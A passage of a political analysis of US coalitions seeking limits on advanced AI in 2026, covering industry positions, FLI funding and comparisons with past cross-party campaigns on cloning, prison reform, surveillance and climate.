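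In mid-September Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. In a partial concession on 29 September, he and six technology executives signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. In early October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

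The accord's premise is that the companies need outside checks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is a hoax. It also gives Republicans a convenient reason not to legislate, because they can say the president has already dealt with the problem. This could damage the coalitions more than Trump's insults do, because a senator who would be embarrassed to call AI harmless can comfortably ask for time to see whether the accord works.

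Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon do not appear to have changed their positions. Hawley wants government testing to be compulsory, so he had little reason to be satisfied with an accord that depends on the companies' cooperation. Blackburn and Bannon spoke at the Future of Life Institute's assembly the day after Trump's "hoax" post, and Bannon's name stayed on its declaration.

They had not openly broken with Trump over AI either. The accord is executive action, as Bannon had wanted, but it is not binding. None of the three is known to have supported Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, though they may have had their own objections to it. Still, Trump's opposition seems to have changed the critics' minds less than it limited how far they would go and how many Republicans joined them.

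His attacks did not reassure the public as a whole. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. In a CNBC survey that UA.News reported, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32 per cent did not. Neither figure is broken down by party, so Republican voters may have become less worried while others became more worried.

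### The companies ask for limits

Some of the pressure for limits now comes from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry had to slow down and also promised to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

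Anthropic has also supported several state transparency laws, and it wants the federal government to be able to fine companies and to "slow or block" the release of dangerous models. Those federal powers would go further than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, under which a company could still release a model that did badly in testing. Reuters reported that OpenAI asked for mandatory national regulation in September 2026. Both companies had expressed support for the amended RAISE Act when Hochul signed it.

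OpenAI's stated position is harder to take at face value. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million to the network that attacked the RAISE Act's author. Brockman was acting for himself, but a New York voter could reasonably wonder whether the donation or the company's stated position reflected OpenAI's real view. In October, Reuters reported that he was calling for AI safeguards while the group he had funded opposed regulation.

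Bannon thinks the companies want regulation so that they can form a cartel. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, though he opposes nearly everything Bannon wants on AI. The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory rests on the same suspicion.

There is something to it. Amodei's second proposal would have competitors agree on how quickly to improve their products. Competition law normally treats such agreements with suspicion, because companies can use them to protect their profits. Anthropic also wants to stop rivals from training their models on its models' answers. Audits and security programmes are also harder for a start-up to afford. (Anthropic's call for tighter controls on chip exports, on the other hand, is close to Bannon's own policy on China.)

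But a law can avoid most of this. The testing bill applies only above a very high threshold of computation, so a small company would have to spend enormous sums on training before the rules affected it. Congress could let a public agency, rather than the companies, decide when they must slow down. The cartel charge is weak against a ban on superintelligence, but Amodei did not ask for a ban, and the companies' proposals would let them continue at a slower pace.

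The best reason for the coalitions to accept the companies' support is that it undermines the main argument against them. A Republican senator can dismiss Sanders, and perhaps Yoshua Bengio, as alarmist, but would find it harder to say the same of people who build the systems and would lose money by slowing down. Their support could also help a bill get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. The main danger is that lawmakers will let the companies write the bill. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept the big developers out of its New Orleans meeting for this reason. Coalition members can welcome a company's support for a bill without letting it control the text.

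### Who pays for the coalition

FLI paid for much of what brought the opponents together, including the declaration and the September assembly. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015, but most of its wealth comes from one later gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, donated digital tokens worth about $665 million on paper, Politico later reported. An endowment this large lets FLI plan campaigns for years without asking members for money or taking any from AI companies.

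FLI's "Protect What's Human" advertising campaign cost up to $8 million, about as much as Leading the Future spent against Bores. FLI is rich for a campaigning charity, but the industry can easily outspend it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, their executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and non-profits before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's gifts, which went to the side that wants more regulation.

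Other AI safety organisations rely heavily on a few rich donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics such as The Dossier, the newsletter that accused effective altruists of infiltrating the right, point to these donors when they call the movement manufactured. The donors also have awkward ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and backs ControlAI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested too. FLI's main demand would stop Anthropic from building superintelligence, so Tallinn is funding a campaign that could cost him a good deal of money, though his investment will still look suspicious to people who already suspect a cartel.

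Unions, churches and parents' groups can answer that they have their own members and that they existed, or had reason to exist, before FLI wanted their signatures. Their concerns about AI did not come from a donor. The American Federation of Teachers has about 1.8 million members, whose dues fund it. The Southern Baptist Convention passed its resolution on AI in 2023, nearly three years before FLI's declaration. Megan Garcia sued a chatbot company over her son's death.

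This answers the claim that the participants are fake, but not the narrower claim that donors shape what they ask for together. A teacher who pays union dues may not have heard of superintelligence, and her leaders' endorsement does not show that she wants to ban it. The unions' own letter to Congress dealt with discrimination and workers' rights, whereas FLI's declaration added a prohibition on superintelligence. Without FLI's money, many of these groups would probably still campaign on jobs and children, but fewer would do so alongside computer scientists who fear extinction.

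AI companies have also funded members of the coalition. In July 2025 the teachers' federation announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, paid for by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The federation's president, Randi Weingarten, later helped draft the declaration, which calls for criminal penalties for some AI executives, so the money does not seem to have kept her from speaking out.

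## How earlier left-right coalitions fared

American political opponents have joined forces on other subjects, with mixed results. Their alliances on criminal justice and on the government's collection of phone records changed federal law. A campaign to ban human cloning got its bill through the House, but the Senate never voted on it. Republican support for action on climate change collapsed after a promising start.

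### Human cloning

The cloning campaign is the closest parallel to the demand for a ban on superintelligence, because its supporters also tried to ban a technology before it existed. In 1998, after scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Republican senators proposed a ban on human cloning. Only 42 senators, all Republicans opposed to abortion, voted to end debate on it. Ted Kennedy, a Democratic senator, saw no need to hurry because nobody could yet clone a human. By early 2001, two teams of scientists had said they would try to clone one.

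Most members of Congress wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. They disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists would put the nucleus of a patient's cell into an egg, grow it into an early embryo and destroy the embryo to extract stem cells. Researchers hoped these cells would help treat diseases such as Parkinson's and diabetes.

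On 31 July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to ban cloning for both reproduction and research, after rejecting an alternative that would have allowed research cloning. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*, 200 of the 221 Republicans voted for the ban, as did 63 of the 210 Democrats. Most of these Democrats came from conservative or blue-collar districts, but 12 were liberals.

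Religious conservatives opposed cloning because they believed that embryos deserve the same protection as other human beings. Left-wing critics mainly objected to what companies would do. In January 2002 nearly 70 of them, including a Greenpeace campaigner and the feminist health writer Judy Norsigian, signed The Nation's *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning*. They opposed existing patents on cloned human embryos and feared that a market in human eggs would tempt women into risky hormone treatment. The Nation's essay *Fusion Biopolitics*, published that month, predicted that biotechnology would increasingly separate social conservatives from free-market libertarians, and left-wing activists from social democratic parties. Commentators made similar predictions about AI when Sanders and Bannon spoke at the same event in 2026.

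The two sides coordinated by email and in small meetings, according to National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002). Anti-abortion groups publicly played down their role so that their new allies could approach Democratic senators. But the left-wing groups had only a handful of lobbyists, while their opponents had a coalition of about 70 companies, universities and associations, a petition from roughly 40 Nobel laureates, and film stars. Patients' groups were especially persuasive. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who opposed abortion, said he could not turn away children dying of cancer "because of an ethical concept".

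Some of the left's support was also shallow. The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition*, which favoured research cloning, found that several people regretted signing the January statement or could not remember doing so. The historian Howard Zinn admitted that he "didn't really know the issues". *As Vote Nears, 100 Liberal Leaders and Experts Tell U.S. Senate* (2002) then announced that more than 100 liberals had asked senators for a ban on cloned babies but only a moratorium on research embryos. The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew his support for a similar petition because he thought that anti-abortion groups had "altered its political meaning" by using it for their own purposes.

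In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored the complete ban. Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. Both bills were a few votes short of a majority. Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, offered to hold a vote on Brownback's bill first. Brownback refused because he feared that if his bill lost, his supporters would vote for the narrower one to get at least some restrictions, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. The talks collapsed in June 2002. The House passed the complete ban again in 2003, by 241 to 155, but the Senate again did not vote on it.

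Congress therefore failed to ban even reproductive cloning, which hardly any members defended. President Bush's bioethics council had the same disagreement. NIH's *Cloning*, an official record of the bills, shows that the council unanimously recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning but split ten to seven on cloning for research, with the majority favoring a four-year moratorium.

Brownback's supporters refused the narrower ban because, as the conservative writer Wesley J. Smith argued in the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows*, nobody could stop a scientist somewhere from implanting a cloned embryo once laboratories had made thousands of them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence make a similar argument for restricting the "precursors" in Sanders's bill. They can expect similar opposition, because a senator who does not want superintelligence may still refuse to restrict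 a model that could help find a cancer drug.

Superintelligence would also be harder to define than cloning, for which a law can name a laboratory procedure. Bush promised to sign the cloning ban, whereas Trump wants to win the race to superintelligence. But the AI campaigners have two advantages. Prominent scientists lead their campaign, while many eminent biologists opposed the cloning ban. And most members of Congress had a side on cloning before they had thought about it, because of their views on abortion, but no older dispute has already divided them on AI.

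### Criminal justice

In the 1980s and 1990s, politicians in both parties competed to be tough on crime, and the prison population soared. *Prison Break*, a 2016 book by the political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles, explains how many conservatives changed their minds. Christian conservatives, senior Republicans, libertarian think tanks and donors built relationships over about 20 years, according to Washington Monthly's review of the book, *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016).

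Conservative prison reformers relied on what the Yale professor Dan Kahan calls "identity vouching", in which a respected member of a political camp assures the others that they can hold an unfamiliar view without betraying their side. Chuck Colson could do this for prison reform because he had worked for Richard Nixon, gone to prison over Watergate and founded a Christian ministry for prisoners. These conservatives criticised prisons in terms their own side already used, as an expensive government programme that often failed. Reason, a libertarian magazine, stressed in its review that they did not borrow progressive arguments.

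Liberals had other reasons. They tended to blame mass incarceration on structural racism and crony capitalism, according to the think tank New America. The two camps could still agree that the country imprisoned too many people and did little to prepare them for release. They could also point to Texas, a Republican state that in 2007 put $241 million into treatment and alternatives to prison rather than build thousands of new cells.

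In *The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy Crime* (Frum 2016), Teles and the conservative writer David Frum discussed the risk that Trump would end all this. The worry was reasonable, since Trump was campaigning on law and order. But his son-in-law Jared Kushner, whose father had been in federal prison, lobbied him for the First Step Act, which Trump endorsed in November 2018. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, had blocked a floor vote on an earlier sentencing bill but allowed one on this bill. The act passed the Senate by 87 to 12 and the House by 358 to 36, with only Republicans against it.

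The First Step Act shortened some mandatory sentences, let people serving long terms under old crack cocaine laws ask for shorter ones, and let many prisoners earn an earlier move out of prison. It applied only to federal prisoners, fewer than one in ten people behind bars. Republican support was not entirely secure afterwards. Ron DeSantis, who had voted for an early version as a congressman, promised to seek its repeal when he ran for president in 2023.

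Recruiters such as Brendan Steinhauser are trying to win conservative support for AI safety, as Colson did for prison reform. Bannon can vouch for it among Trump's supporters, and evangelical pastors can do so in their churches. But most of this work on AI began in 2025, so the recruiters have had about two years, compared with twenty for prison reform. They also lack a conservative state to use as an example, as prison reformers had in Texas, because the White House helped to stop Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah and DeSantis could not get his through the Florida House.

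Trump's change of mind on prison reform in 2018 is encouraging for anyone who hopes he will change it on AI, but prison reform was much easier for him to support. It was expected to save money, and the country's largest police union supported the bill. Binding limits on AI would restrict companies whose investments he regards as a national achievement.

### Surveillance

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, both from Michigan, quickly proposed an amendment to stop this bulk collection.

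In July 2013, the House rejected the Amash amendment on NSA surveillance by 217 votes to 205. Democrats voted 111 to 83 for it, and Republicans voted 134 to 94 against it. Both parties' leaders, the White House and the Heritage Foundation opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Amash NSA Push Falls Just Short After Spirited Debate* (2013). LegBranch's *How Can We Explain the Amash Vote to Defund the NSA?* (2013) found that liberals and conservatives had voted together against the moderates, which is rare in the House. The American Civil Liberties Union had lobbied the left to support the amendment, and the Tea Party group FreedomWorks had lobbied the right.

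The vote was more influential than most defeats. Aftergood (2013), in *Fractured Consensus*, doubted that any intelligence programme could last long with 49 per cent of the House against it, and bulk collection did not. The USA Freedom Act, which ended it, failed in the Senate in 2014 but passed the House in May 2015 by 338 to 88. The Senate approved it on 2 June by 67 to 32, and Barack Obama signed it that day.

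The law that the NSA relied on expired on 1 June 2015, which helped the reformers because senators who wanted to keep some access to phone records had to pass a bill. A federal appeals court had also ruled in May that the law did not authorise bulk collection. Under the compromise, phone companies kept the records and the government needed a court order to search them. Amash voted against it because he thought it too weak.

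The same coalition has had less success with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that members of both parties have spent almost two decades trying to require officials to get a court's approval before searching these messages for an American's information. In April 2024 their proposal failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

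Section 702 came up for renewal again in April 2026. The House voted for a three-year extension by 235 to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). The Senate would not accept it because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, and Congress agreed only to a 45-day extension. In June the House rejected another short extension by 198 to 218, and the law lapsed.

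The House's rejection of the FISA extension was less of a victory for the privacy coalition than it looks. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) reports that most of the Democrats who voted no were protesting against Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, who had no national security experience, as acting intelligence director. The conservatives who voted with them wanted reforms. Neither group obtained the warrant requirement, and existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting intelligence until March 2027.

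*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by November leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Supporters of preemption had hoped to do the same with their own proposal in 2025.

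The surveillance fights most resemble the fight over the state-law moratorium. In both, the coalition could win if Congress failed to pass a measure. A coalition that wants to limit advanced AI cannot win this way, because companies can keep building models unless Congress stops them. An expiry date, like the one on Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme, could even hurt such a coalition, since the programme would end unless Congress renewed it.

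The two coalitions also want different things from the government. Amash and Conyers both wanted it to do less, which suits libertarians. Most AI proposals would have it do more, and a conservative who distrusts the NSA may not want federal inspectors in an AI laboratory either.

### Climate change

Republicans once joined Democrats in calling for action on climate change. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect, and he signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. In 2003 Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, forced a vote on limiting greenhouse gas emissions. The Senate rejected the proposal by 55 to 43, with six Republicans in favour. McCain still supported such limits when he ran for president in 2008.

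The alliance soon collapsed. Only eight House Republicans voted for the Democrats' 2009 climate bill, which passed the House 219 to 212 but not the Senate. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had voted against that bill but wanted a carbon tax, lost his primary in 2010. No Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law.

Voters also moved apart on climate change. The political scientists Egan and Mullin note in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned when the issue first attracted political attention. The two parties' voters are now about equally concerned about AI, but the climate case shows that similar levels of concern don't guarantee that an issue will stay out of party politics.

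Scholars disagree about what went wrong. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of climate advocacy in Congress, reports that many of them blame companies, conservative donors and think tanks for spreading doubt about climate science. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on the Democrats, arguing that Republican voters heard Democratic leaders call for action and reacted against it. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, adds that the denial campaign peaked in the late 1990s and that conservative media rarely featured climate sceptics.

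These explanations are compatible. Companies could have persuaded Republican politicians to oppose climate laws while the prominence of Democrats such as Al Gore put off Republican voters. Donors could also punish Republicans who disagreed with them by paying for a primary opponent.

Disbelief in the science cannot explain all of the opposition to climate policy. In national surveys in 2014 and 2016, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that most Republicans believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats did. In their experiment, people in both parties supported a climate policy more when they thought their own party had proposed it. Four former members of Congress said politicians behaved in much the same way.

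This evidence suggests that having Sanders as the best-known sponsor of a ban on superintelligence is a risk for the AI campaigners. Republicans may come to see the danger as his issue, especially now that Trump has called it a hoax, a word he has also used for climate change. A Republican bill with the same aim might improve the chances of a ban more than another speech by Sanders would.

The comparison with climate coalitions has limits. Bannon and Hawley have their own case against AI companies, based on citizenship, work and faith, and Bannon has a large conservative audience. Few Republicans who wanted climate laws had either. AI companies are also less closely tied to one party than coal and oil companies were. They fund candidates in both parties, and some of them ask for regulation.

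### Five points of comparison

The table compares the four cases on conditions that might explain why some coalitions changed the law and others did not.

| Condition | Cloning | Criminal justice | Phone records | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific demand | Yes, but allies split over research | Yes, in a narrow bill | Yes | Varied between limits, taxes and treaties |
| Party leaders | Bush in favour, Daschle against the full ban | Trump and leaders of both parties by late 2018 | Against in 2013, mostly in favour in 2015 | Democrats in favour, Republicans increasingly against |
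| Organised opponents | Biotechnology companies, universities, patients | Some prosecutors and conservative senators | Intelligence officials and their allies | Fossil fuel companies and conservative donors |
| Independent reasons | Embryos; corporate power | Cost and redemption; racial injustice | Limited government; civil liberties | Weaker on the right |
| Block or enact | Enact | Enact | Enact, with help from an expiry date | Enact |
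| Result | No federal law | First Step Act | USA Freedom Act | Laws without Republican votes |

A left-right coalition seems to form more easily when each side has its own reasons, but those reasons are not enough to pass a law. Opponents of cloning had excellent reasons on both the left and the right and still failed to pass one. They also had a specific demand, but writing it down showed that they disagreed about research. The 33 principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* have not yet been tested in this way.

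Support from party leaders fits the results better. Prison reform and the phone-records bill both passed after leaders who had resisted them gave way. The cloning campaign had the president's support, but that was not enough because Daschle decided what the Senate voted on. Starting in January, Democrats will decide what both chambers vote on and Trump will still have his veto, so an AI bill will need support from leaders of both parties.

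The strength of the opposition mattered too. Prison reformers did not have to defeat a united industry with billions of dollars at stake, but opponents of cloning faced companies and patients who said it would lead to cures. AI companies can also promise cures and have far more money, though some of them support at least some of what the coalitions want.

These are only four cases, and they are well known partly because something dramatic happened in each. Their conditions also influence one another. Trump's endorsement of the First Step Act, for example, probably reduced opposition to it, so it is hard to say how much the endorsement and the weaker opposition each contributed to its passage.

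Both successful coalitions accepted much less than many of their members wanted. Prison reformers settled for modest changes to federal sentences, and privacy campaigners let phone companies keep the records. Brownback refused to risk a partial ban on cloning, and no ban passed. For people who want to prohibit superintelligence, the equivalent compromise might be mandatory testing. Some would accept it as a first step, but anyone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone has a strong reason to refuse a law that lets companies keep trying to build it.
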